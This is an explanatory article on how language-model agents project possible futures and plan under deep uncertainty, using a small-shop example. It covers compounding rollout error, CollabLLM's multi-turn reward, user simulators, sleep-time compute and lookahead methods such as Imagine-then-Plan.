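# How AI agents project possible futures, and how to plan when the future is deeply uncertain

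## How scenarios, forecasts and plans differ, and what deep uncertainty is

Forward projection means working out one or more ways events could unfold from the present situation. People do it when they draw up a budget or prepare for a flood. AI agents built on language models now do it too, whether for the next reply in a conversation or for a year or more of business. The methods come partly from machine learning and partly from policy analysis, where planners have long had to make decisions whose results arrive decades later.

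Suppose the owner of a small shop has such an agent run it for a year. In January the agent writes three sentences in its log: "Sales could collapse in March," "There is a 20% chance that sales will collapse in March," and "I will cut orders in March." These sentences make quite different claims about the same month.

A scenario is a plausible, internally consistent account of how events could unfold, offered without the claim that they will. "Sales could collapse in March" is a scenario for a shop. According to Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, the usual test is that each event follows from those before it and nobody can prove the story impossible. Some people may still think it exceedingly unlikely. Good sales in March therefore would not refute the shop's scenario, but it would be a bad scenario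 if it described the shop losing its customers to a competitor that had closed in February. Planners who work with scenarios, as the oil company Shell did, write several at once, because a single story shows little of the range of what might happen.

The sentence with the 20% is a forecast, a claim about what will happen that someone can score later. The outcome in one March is weak evidence of whether the 20% was right, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. Over a hundred such forecasts, about twenty of the events should occur. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration.

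"I will cut orders in March" is a plan, a course of action that someone intends to carry out. The agent may keep to it or drop it, and it may turn out to be unwise. The plan can also affect the forecast, because smaller orders leave the shelves half empty, which alone could depress sales. The 20% forecast therefore needs a condition, such as "if orders stay as they are". *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, the 2021 glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the United Nations body that assesses climate research), states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts" and that a projection, unlike a prediction, is conditional on assumptions that may or may not come true.

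### Agents, world models and rollouts

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. A language-model agent runs the model in a loop. Software supplies a goal and a description of the current situation, the model writes an action (place an order, change a price, send an email), other software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input before the next action. The agent in the shop might repeat this loop thousands of times a year.

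Such an agent can act directly on what it sees, or it can project first. To project, it needs a world model, something that predicts the next state of its surroundings from the present state and an action. This may be a hand-written simulator, a neural network trained on recorded sequences of events, or the language model itself, prompted to describe what would happen if, for example, the price of milk went up. A rollout is one simulated sequence of actions and their predicted results. Lookahead means comparing rollouts of several candidate actions before taking one, and the horizon is how far ahead a projection reaches, in turns, steps or time.

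People run short rollouts in their heads. Lempert and colleagues cite Klein (1998), who found that people's mental simulations generally contain no more than three key variables and six transitions. A computer can simulate as many steps as the available computing power allows. The usefulness of the later steps depends on how well the world model captures the surroundings, and for some decisions nobody knows what a good model would look like.

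### Risk and deep uncertainty

Some of the shop's uncertainty is fairly easy to handle. Its records show how often the freezer breaks down, and if the chance is 5% a year and a breakdown costs $2,000, the expected loss is $100 a year. This is risk in the narrow sense, probability multiplied by consequence. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) contrasts it with situations where the probabilities are imprecise, contested or unknown. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, typically because the situation is close to unique.

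The definition of deep uncertainty in Lempert and colleagues goes further than missing probabilities. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right conceptual model, meaning how the main driving forces act on one another;
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in that model;
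- how to value the possible outcomes.

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), who use language models to help build planning models, shorten the three to model, parameter and objective uncertainty. The IPCC's glossary now has almost the same definition.

Each part has been the subject of real disputes. One dispute over a model concerned World3, the early-1970s computer simulation behind the book *The Limits to Growth*, which tended strongly to end in economic collapse. Economists objected that it left out prices, which push people to use less of a scarce resource or find a substitute. Lempert and colleagues point out that no test can settle what such a model should contain when the data needed to check it won't exist for decades. Their example for probabilities is the likelihood that new technology will make it much cheaper to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The evidence cannot bring everyone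 to agree on one number, and they expect each side to pick the number that favours its policy. Disagreement over values disrupted the IPCC's attempt in the 1990s to weigh climate damage against the cost of preventing it. Its economists could not agree on how heavily to discount future damage, and their sharpest quarrel was over what money value to put on a life in rich and in poor countries.

A shop can face all of this on a small scale. The loyalty card may bring customers back, or it may appeal mostly to customers who would have come back anyway. Nobody can say how likely the council is to dig up the street. The owner may also care more about passing the shop on to her daughter than about this year's profit, and the agent will not find that preference in the accounts.

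The standard method for choosing under uncertainty is to predict the possible outcomes of each option, weight them by their probabilities and take the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues accept that this is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. But they argue that under deep uncertainty, people don't know the probabilities or disagree about them. They propose looking instead for plans that do acceptably across many futures, an approach they call robust decision making.

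Arguably, anyone who has to act puts odds on the future, whether she admits it or not. Knight accepted much of this. He held that someone facing a single decision turns her opinion into a ratio and feels about it as she would about any other probability. That seems right for one person deciding alone, but it doesn't help two people whose ratios differ, and the ratio may be a poor one. So when an agent gives a March collapse a 20% chance, the figure looks like a forecast, but readers can't tell from it alone whether it is based on a hundred past Marches or on nothing.

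### What happens to probability along a chain of steps

Even with sound probabilities for every step, a projection of several steps is less certain than it looks. When steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another, the probability that all of them happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Say the agent works out how the shop could recover by summer: a cheaper supplier agrees to terms, the first delivery arrives on time, the new bread sells, word gets round, and the evening customers return. If each step has a probability of 80%, the whole account has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Every link is likely and the story is still twice as likely to fail as to come true. (The shop might recover in some other way, so 0.33 is the probability of this account and not of a recovery.)

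The same arithmetic applies to the accuracy of a rollout. If a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a 20-step rollout has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, of being right throughout. In general, if independent errors occur at a rate of e per step, the probability of at least one error by step t is 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) uses this formula to explain the results of a test across three small simulated worlds. A language model serving as the simulator got none of 24 twenty-step rollouts exactly right, while programs that had passed a check before use got all 24 right. The language model's first error came, on average, between the first and second steps in one world and around the eleventh in another. Exact agreement is a strict standard, since a rollout with one harmless error may still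 lead to the right order of milk.

Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps likely to be completed without error. If steps are independent and each is 95% accurate, a chain of up to 13 steps has at least an even chance of being entirely correct. At 99% accuracy, the limit rises to 68 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws the same lesson for language models that carry out long tasks, and warns that tests on short tasks can hide this kind of progress.

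But steps often depend on one another, and then simply multiplying their individual probabilities can give a result that is too high or too low. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Five steps at 80% each could all happen together with a probability anywhere between 0 and 0.8. The probability is 0.8 when the steps either all happen or all fail, as they nearly would if everything in the recovery story depended on whether the supplier is honest. The checked programs are close to this case. If a program is right, every step of every rollout is right. If it contains a mistake, the same mistake can recur in every rollout, though people can look for it in one place.

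A different weakness of rollouts from a learned world model is that early mistakes carry into later predictions, because the model uses each predicted state as the input for its next prediction. If the agent wrongly predicts forty loaves in stock on Monday, its prediction for Tuesday starts with too many loaves. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives this as a reason a model that predicts single steps accurately can still fail over a long horizon.

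How fast a model's prediction errors grow depends on the environment. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which a gap between two states can widen in one step. For L above 1, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error after H steps at roughly εLᴴ/(L − 1). With L at 1.2, the error after twenty steps can reach about 190 times ε, though actual errors may be far smaller. With L below 1, old errors shrink. For example, a Monday delivery that always fills the shelves to the same level wipes out any error about stock that built up during the week.

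Experiments with language models show how errors spread and some ways to limit them. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), researchers planted a made-up fact in the model's representation of the situation. A model that used each predicted state as input for the next prediction kept carrying the false fact forward, but the fact's effect faded in a design that reasoned through the intermediate steps without that feedback. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports a related effect, in which models carrying out tasks make more mistakes once their input contains their own earlier mistakes. Using larger models did not fix this, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced it.

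Fresh observations help too. *From Word to World* (2025) trained a language model to simulate text-based environments. Its consistency scores reflect whether action sequences worked out inside the model still work in the real environment. The scores were 96%, 91% and 92% in three environments with a clear structure. In more open-ended environments the simulations drifted, and feeding in real observations reduced the drift substantially. In the shop example, this would mean counting the bread from time to time.

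### Two questions for any projection

Accurate prediction is only useful to an agent if it leads to better choices, and it does not always do so. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. Over short horizons, the more accurate versions planned better. Over a longer one, the two most accurate versions planned worse than a control that took random actions. Each figure rests on 50 attempts, and the versions also differed in how much past information they took in, so accuracy may not be the cause. One plausible explanation is that an agent that searches many rollouts for the best result tends to find those where its model is too optimistic, a problem that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls model exploitation. Any agent that looks ahead should therefore be tested on whether it makes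 better decisions with projections than without them.

The other question is whether readers can tell which parts of a projection are scenarios, forecasts or plans. When the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios in 2000, it came under pressure to attach probabilities or to name a "most likely" one. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* reports that the scenario writers refused because they said this would mislead. Those writers could at least explain what they had meant, but the owner of the shop has only the log. If an entry reads "March: sales down, orders halved", she needs to know whether it describes something possible, something the agent expects, or something it intends to do.

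## Projecting the next turns of a conversation: CollabLLM

The shortest horizon an agent can work with is the next few turns of a conversation. Suppose the shop's owner types, "Write to the dairy about the Monday delivery." She wants to move it to Tuesday but hasn't said so. Her assistant can guess and write a letter at once, or ask what she wants from the dairy. The question looks less helpful than a finished letter, and its benefit only appears a turn or two later, when the letter says what she wanted.

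The usual way of training assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback, doesn't take that later benefit into account. People compare replies to the same message, and training makes the kind of reply they preferred more likely. Each reply is scored on its own, so if raters like the letter better, the model learns to write letters, even if many of them turn out to be wrong. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested two models from 2024 on ambiguous questions where the right response was to ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-4o asked 15% of the time, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B asked 16%. The paper's method, also called CollabLLM, trains a model on a score that depends on how the conversation continues.

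### Scoring a reply by what follows it

During training, the assistant writes a candidate reply to the user's latest message. A second language model simulates the user and responds, and the two continue for a set number of turns. The software repeats this several times from the same candidate, and the continuations differ because both models choose their words partly at random. Each continuation is a rollout, with the simulated user as the world model. Each whole conversation gets a score, and the average score is the candidate's reward.

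Wu and colleagues call the result the multiturn-aware reward. In slightly simplified notation it is

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R\*(h, m, f | g) ]

where m is the candidate reply, h the conversation so far, g the user's goal and f a simulated continuation. E is the average over the continuations that might follow, which they estimate from three samples of at most two turns each. R\* is the score of a whole conversation, which they approximate as

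R\* ≈ S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S measures success at the task. The software extracts the final answer from the conversation and compares it with a reference, or runs tests on it if it is code. The middle term penalizes length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user has to read or write. The penalty reaches its cap of 1 at 10,000 tokens for documents and at 2,000 for code and maths. J is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant was.

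GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It has access to the user's goal, for example the full text of the article the user supposedly has in mind, but the assistant doesn't. Its instructions are to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes, mention preferences and end the chat once the goal is met.

After training, the assistant replies without simulating future turns. The projected conversations affect its choices only through what it learned from them, whereas an agent that uses lookahead runs new simulations each time it acts.

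For the letter to the dairy, the scores might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Continuation | S | Length penalty | J | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a complaint about late milk | Owner explains, second letter is good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| | Owner explains badly, second letter is half right | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| | Owner gives up | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
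| Asks what she wants from the dairy | Owner answers clearly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| | Owner forgets to name the new day | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| | Owner says "just write it" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The letter averages 0.6 and the question averages 1.1, so training makes the model more likely to ask the question. A rater who saw only the two replies might well have preferred the letter.

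The owner's goal is the same in all six rows. In another training conversation with the same opening, she might really want to complain about late milk. The letter might then score 1.5 and the question 1.3, because asking only took up her time. If p is the share of conversations in which she wants to complain, the question has the higher average reward when 0.5(1 − p) > 0.2p, which means p is below about 71%. The assistant never states this probability. It learns a habit that suits the mix of goals and users in its training but may suit other users badly.

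Wu and colleagues describe a similar case from their coding task. The user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model's code also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences, and its code later passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the original model's reply, but the multi-turn reward was clearly higher for the question when calculated over the next two or three turns. Wu and colleagues chose two turns as the best balance between benefit and computation, so a question that only saves trouble at the fifth turn isn't rewarded for doing so.

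### What the training changed

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks and compared the result with the original model, with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions and make suggestions. The tests used 100 articles, 600 coding problems and 200 hard maths problems. The figures for CollabLLM come from the version that kept generating new simulated conversations during training and learned from pairs of better and worse replies.

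| Task | Measure | Original model | With prompt | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an article | Similarity to the target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding | Code that passes the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths | Correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues summarize this as an average improvement of 18.5% over the best baseline, which is a relative figure. In absolute terms, the gains over the prompted model were between 1.8 and 4 points, and the trained model still failed most of the coding and maths problems. Ratings of interactivity rose by 46%, but training had rewarded much the same quality.

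The stronger evidence comes from a study of 201 online workers. Each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns, without knowing which one they had. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the baselines, and people spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model. People took longest with the prompted model, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions.

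CollabLLM had a milder form of the same fault. On the test that included ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of them, up from 16% for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on about 28% of the clear questions, compared with fewer than 10% for the original model.

### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and the simulated tests, so we can't tell from those results whether the assistant had adapted to people or to GPT-4o-mini. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely such simulators match people. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same agent. They then scored similarity to people from 0 to 100, based on style, behaviour, task outcomes and ratings. Different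 groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0 and GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

The simulators were more polite and patient than real people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. The agent completed 64% of the tasks with people and up to 78% with simulators. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing, which are closer to CollabLLM's tasks.

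These faults can distort the value of a question in either direction. A simulated user who patiently answers everything makes asking look better than it is. If the owner always replied "just write it", the question in the example would average 0.6, no better than the letter. But Zhou and colleagues also found that simulators reveal more information at the start than people do, which leaves less to ask about. The judge's rating is also doubtful, because OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rated the interactions more generously than the people who took part in them.

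In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a simulator's realism affects the assistant it trains. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, in the same way except for the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, with some of the same instructions as CollabLLM's simulator. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people did writing tasks like those in the CollabLLM study. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one.

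The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is indistinguishable from chance. The one trained with the realistic simulator won 58.1% (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). In automated tests, giving the role-playing simulator personality descriptions improved the assistant, but not enough to match the one trained with the realistic simulator. Using a larger model as the simulator improved the assistant only when the simulator had learned from real messages. The realistic simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and absent in maths and coding, where the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on the user.

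This doesn't overturn CollabLLM's own study. Suh and colleagues used a smaller assistant and scored each conversation as a whole, while CollabLLM scores each reply by simulating what follows it. Their participants also judged replies one turn at a time, which may count against questions that only help later in the conversation. But the comparison between simulators is fair, and it suggests that CollabLLM's method would benefit from a more realistic simulated user.

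Good simulated users have proved hard to build. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants make worse simulated users, and trained a model called UserLM to play the user. GPT-4o's score on coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM played the user. Part of that fall may be due to flaws in UserLM. In the customer-service comparison it scored 62.0, ten points below GPT-4o-mini, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak results of such specialised models to trouble following complex instructions.

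Better prompts do not easily make simulated users realistic either. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Rewritten prompts changed the averages, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones, scoring at least 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Recent work has therefore turned to further training. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) starts with a model that has learned from real users and rewards it for keeping to the user's goal and sounding natural. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulators on 13 categories of realistic behaviour, which raised their score on one test of likeness to real users from 73.9 to 80.2.

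*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, and concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. That may be true for comparing many assistants quickly, provided that people then repeat a sample of the tests, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. Simulators are harder to rely on for training, because the assistant can learn to exploit their oddities. Even a realistic simulator can become unreliable as the assistant changes and leads conversations into situations unlike any in the simulator's training data. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulation from a real conversation and projecting only a few turns, so that errors have little time to build up.

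### Working ahead before the user returns

An assistant can also project what a user will ask in the next session. When the owner closes her laptop at six, the assistant still has the shop's accounts and is idle until she returns. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) has a model use this idle time to think about the material it already has and prepare for likely questions.

Normally a model gets a context c (the accounts) and a question q together, and answers using an amount of compute B. With sleep-time compute, the model first expands c into c′ by adding conclusions and intermediate results that might be useful later. When the question arrives, the model answers from q and c′ using a much smaller amount of compute b. Here the model uses its projection to decide what to prepare, whereas CollabLLM simulates conversations to choose a reply.

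To test this, they gave the model maths problems without the final question, let it prepare, and then gave it the question. On school-level problems and on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, it used about a fifth of the tokens to answer as accurately as it did without preparation. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. OpenAI's o1, a model that already reasoned at length before answering, gained little.

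Preparing in idle time reduces the tokens needed to answer, but the preparation also has a cost. Lin and colleagues count a token at answering time as ten times as expensive as one in idle time, because fast responses cost more to provide. Suppose an answer takes 500 tokens without preparation and 100 with it, and preparing takes 6,000. If an idle-time token costs one unit, a single question costs 5,000 units without preparation and 7,000 with it. If ten questions share the same preparation, the cost falls to 1,600 units each. In their test, with ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5.

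The savings also depend on how well the model can predict the question. Lin and colleagues measured predictability by the probability that another language model, Llama2-70B, gave to the question after reading the context. They sorted the school-level problems into five groups by predictability and found that preparing helped more as the questions became more predictable. One of the most predictable problems described a field of grapes with a yearly harvest and asked how many grapes it would yield in two years. One of the least predictable described a walk to a grocery store, and its question added that the walkers had already lost 48 minutes getting coffee, which the model could not have prepared for. The predictable questions were also simpler, so the measure may partly reflect difficulty.

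With a large budget at answering time, preparing in advance made results slightly worse, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. A small test on 33 changes to real software showed the same pattern. Preparing cut the tokens used at answering time by a factor of up to about 1.5 when the budget was small, but working only after the request arrived gave better results when it was large.

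Notes that a model writes in idle time can also leave out how uncertain its conclusions were. *Sleep-time Compute* instructs a model that is uncertain to consider the possible conclusions and then "state the most likely new facts that would replace the old facts". This does little harm in a maths problem, where most of the inferences are arithmetic. But in the shop, "sales probably fell because of the roadworks" could become "sales fell because of the roadworks" overnight. The instructions for the quickest answers then tell the model not to recompute anything already in its notes.

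ProAct, the system in *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), keeps more of this information. It predicts what the user may need next and records a confidence and a reason for each prediction. It drops the unlikely predictions and scores the rest for relevance, timeliness and how much they would add to the information it already has. If a prediction scores high enough, ProAct gathers evidence and records where it came from. It then offers the result at once, holds it for a later reply or stores it silently.

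In a test of 200 scenarios, ProAct cut the average number of turns needed to finish from 8.1 to 6.9, and unsupported claims fell by 28%. But the users were simulated, and Hu and colleagues had built the scenarios so that some needs followed predictably from earlier ones. The reduction in turns for real users depends on how often their next question is that predictable.

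## Imagining the result of each action before taking it: Imagine-then-Plan

Unlike CollabLLM, an agent that uses lookahead runs its simulations when it chooses an action, so its choice can reflect its current situation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that describe situations in text, reports that many language-model agents instead go straight from what they observe to the next action, with no explicit model of how their surroundings will change.

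### Propose, simulate and score

Agents that look ahead mostly follow one pattern. The agent lists a few candidate actions, a world model predicts the result of each, and a scoring rule picks one. The score usually has two parts: what the action brings immediately, and how good a position it leads to. Holt, Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, write the score of an action a in situation o as

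Q(o, a) = r′ − λ + γV(o′)

where r′ is the predicted immediate reward, o′ is the predicted next situation, and V(o′) is an estimate of all the reward still to come from there. λ is a small charge for each step, which favours quick solutions. γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose it is four o'clock and the shop has twenty unsold loaves. The agent can halve the price or leave it alone. The world model predicts $35 of sales by closing time at half price and $20 at full price. But regular customers may learn to wait for the discount, so the agent values tomorrow at $70 if it halves the price and $90 if it doesn't. With γ at 0.9 and λ at zero, half price scores 35 + 63 = 98 and full price scores 20 + 81 = 101, so the agent leaves the price alone. The $70 is a language model's guess, and if the guess had been $74, the agent would have halved the price.

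The agent can delay the guess by also simulating tomorrow and the day after, but the amount of computation grows quickly. With 3 possible actions at each step, there are 3⁵ = 243 rollouts for 5 steps and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for 10. Even if rollouts with the same beginning share their early steps, the world model has to make 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 predictions to plan five steps ahead for one decision. At two seconds per prediction, that takes about twelve minutes.

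Two earlier systems, MuZero (2020) and Reasoning via Planning (2023), save computation by simulating mainly the branches that look best so far. MuZero learned its own model of each board game or Atari game it played. Reasoning via Planning uses one language model both to propose steps and to predict their results.

### One imagined path for each decision

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) reduces the number of predictions further by imagining a single path for each decision. Looking five steps ahead then takes five predictions instead of 363.

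Liu and colleagues extend a standard formal setting, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this setting, each action leads to a new state of the surroundings and may earn a reward, but the agent sees only part of the state. For example, a mug in a closed drawer is part of the state, but the agent can't see it. Liu and colleagues add an imagined future to what the agent can see, and call the result a partially observable and imaginable Markov decision process.

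At step t, the agent reads the observed state sₜ, a piece of text, and chooses a depth Kₜ between 0 and a fixed maximum. It proposes an action, and the world model predicts the next state. The agent proposes another action from that predicted state, and the two continue for Kₜ steps. If τₜ is the resulting path, the agent draws its real action from

aₜ ~ π( · | sₜ, τₜ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the language model that gives each possible action a probability. Those probabilities depend on both the current observation and the imagined future. When Kₜ is 0, the agent acts on the observation alone.

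Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a shelf, and the agent has just picked up a dirty one. It imagines walking to the shelf and putting the mug down, and the world model predicts a dirty mug on the shelf. The agent recognizes that this wouldn't complete the task and goes to the sink instead, without having simulated that route. A full search would have compared both routes, but this method relies on the language model to identify the problem with the imagined path and come up with a better one.

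The imagined path also has no probability attached. If the world model predicts that the drawer contains a mug, the agent can't tell whether that was nearly certain or just one of ten possibilities.

The world model is itself a small language model. It is trained on expert demonstrations and on attempts by a partly trained agent, so it learns what happens after poor actions as well as good ones.

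### Choosing how far to look

A short imagined path can miss a problem that appears later, but a long one takes more computation and contains more errors. Liu and colleagues therefore let the agent choose how many steps ahead to imagine for each decision. They built two versions of the method.

The prompted version doesn't require training the agent further. Given the first prompt, the language model chooses the depth, which is the number of steps to imagine. Given the second, the world model writes that many steps. Given the last, the agent considers whether the imagined steps show progress, contradictions or missing subgoals, then picks one action from the list the environment allows.

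The trained version adds a small component to the language model that predicts the depth. Expert demonstrations show which action the expert took but not how far ahead it would have helped to look, so Liu and colleagues had to construct that information. For each expert action e, they tried every allowed depth k and chose the one with the highest value of

log p(e | sₜ, τ⁽ᵏ⁾) − λk

The first term is high when an imagined path of k steps makes the agent likely to take the expert's action. The second is a penalty for each imagined step, which the paper lists as 0.2. Suppose the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 0.30 with no lookahead, 0.45 with one step, 0.60 with two and 0.65 with three. The scores are −1.20, −1.00, −0.91 and −1.03, so the label is two steps. A third step raises the probability slightly, but not enough to offset the added penalty.

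These labels may be misleading. To produce the imagined paths, Liu and colleagues had the world model follow the expert's actions, so a path can reveal the answer. A high score for a given depth might therefore not mean that foresight is useful.

In the next stage of training, the agent learns to imitate both the expert's actions and the depth labels. In the last stage, it practises in the environment with reinforcement learning, receiving the environment's reward minus a penalty for each imagined step and each real one. This can correct what the agent learned from bad labels, because looking ahead now increases its reward only if it leads to more success.

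### What Imagine-then-Plan achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the method with three small base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly in three text-based simulated environments. The agent has to do household chores in ALFWorld, carry out school science experiments in ScienceWorld, and find and buy a product that fits a description in WebShop. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with Qwen3-8B. ScienceWorld has separate test sets for seen and unseen tasks.

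| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no lookahead (ReAct) | 19.3 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| Reasoning via Planning | 28.6 | 15.5 | 27.1 | 12.4 |
| Imagine-then-Plan, prompted | 41.4 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
| Trained to imitate experts | 70.7 | 56.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Best other trained method | 82.1 | 60.3 | 54.3 | 61.2 |
| Imagine-then-Plan, trained | 88.6 | 61.9 | 57.0 | 68.1 |

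On ALFWorld, the prompted version succeeded more than twice as often as the agent without lookahead, but most of that gain may come from extra computation. Liu and colleagues gave a similar amount of computation to an agent that generated several candidate actions and chose among them without imagining their results. It completed 36.4% of the tasks, so imagination accounts for about 5 of the 22 percentage points gained. In the same comparison for trained agents, imagination added about 10 points.

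The trained version had the highest success rate with all three base models, usually by less than 3 points. With Qwen3-8B, it beat the best other trained method by nine tasks out of 140 on ALFWorld and three out of 194 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks. Its lead was much larger on StableToolBench, a test of using software tools, where the trained version scored 68% and the best other method scored 44%.

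Liu and colleagues compared agents that chose how many steps to look ahead with agents that always looked ahead by the same number. As the fixed depth increased, success peaked at a moderate depth and then fell, while computation kept increasing. Agents that chose their own depth succeeded more often and used less computation. They also did better than agents that picked a depth at random, which suggests that the benefit comes from matching the depth to the situation and not just from varying it.

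Without the reinforcement learning stage, success fell from 88.6% to 71.4% on ALFWorld and from 59.7% to 46.0% on ScienceWorld. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent needs this stage to learn when to use the world model. But 71.4% is almost exactly what imitating experts achieved without any lookahead, so the labelled depths seem to have contributed little by themselves. Reinforcement learning can also improve an agent that never looks ahead. Training such an agent with the same reinforcement learning would show how much of the 17-point difference on ALFWorld is due to lookahead.

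Looking ahead also takes time. The trained version took a median of 14 seconds per decision, about 8 of them spent imagining, and one decision in twenty took more than 32 seconds. That may be fast enough for the shop's weekly order but too slow when a customer is waiting at the till.

The small trained world models gave the prompted agent better results than DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model that had no training on ALFWorld. *From Word to World* found something similar when it measured single predictions. After seeing three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next ALFWorld observation exactly 77% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the environment did so 99.9% of the time.

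### Adding facts from earlier attempts

LWM-Planner, built by Holt and colleagues, improves its predictions without training any model. After each attempt at a task, a language model reads the record and writes short facts that would have helped, such as "there is a hole at (3,0)". The system then replays the attempt with each new fact added to the world model's input, and keeps the fact only if the predictions improve. It also drops facts that the next attempt contradicts.

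In the next attempt, the system uses these facts to propose actions, simulate them and estimate their value. It searches a small tree, for example four actions at each step to a depth of three, which makes 64 rollouts. It then takes the action with the highest estimated value, Q.

The lake game Holt and colleagues used shows how this helps. The agent crosses a grid where some squares are holes, and falling into one ends the attempt. A world model that lacks the holes' locations may predict a safe crossing every time. After one fall, the agent has the location of one hole, and its simulations avoid it.

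Holt and colleagues compared the full system with an agent that had the facts but no lookahead, and with a plain agent that had neither. The figures are total rewards over 300 steps.

| Environment | Facts and lookahead | Facts only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, 4×4 | 31.8 | 20.2 | −265.2 |
| CrafterMini (gathering materials and making tools) | 150.3 | 149.7 | 92.0 |
| ALFWorld, task A | 21.3 | 4.7 | 12.6 |
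| ALFWorld, task B | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.8 |
| ALFWorld, task C | 19.5 | 10.6 | 12.5 |

Facts accounted for most of the improvement on the lake and in CrafterMini. On two of the three ALFWorld tasks, facts alone made the agent worse, and it beat the plain agent only when it had both facts and lookahead. Tree of Thoughts, which looks ahead without learning facts, also did worse than the plain agent on all three ALFWorld tasks, scoring between 1.0 and 5.2.

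The averages come from at most ten runs, and the results vary a lot between runs. The 95% confidence interval for the full system on task A runs from about 12 to 31, which includes the plain agent's 12.6. The intervals for tasks B and C also include the plain agent's results. The check on new facts is also weak, because it uses the same attempt that produced them. If bread sold badly on one wet Tuesday, "nobody buys bread when it rains" would pass because it would improve the predictions for that Tuesday.

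### Writing the world model as a program

In these systems, a language model serves as the world model, but it can instead write a program that serves as one. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write such programs for four Atari games. The model received recorded moves, chosen to include rare events such as collisions, and a file describing the game's objects, controls and layout. It wrote several Python programs, and the researchers kept the one that best predicted moves the model hadn't been given.

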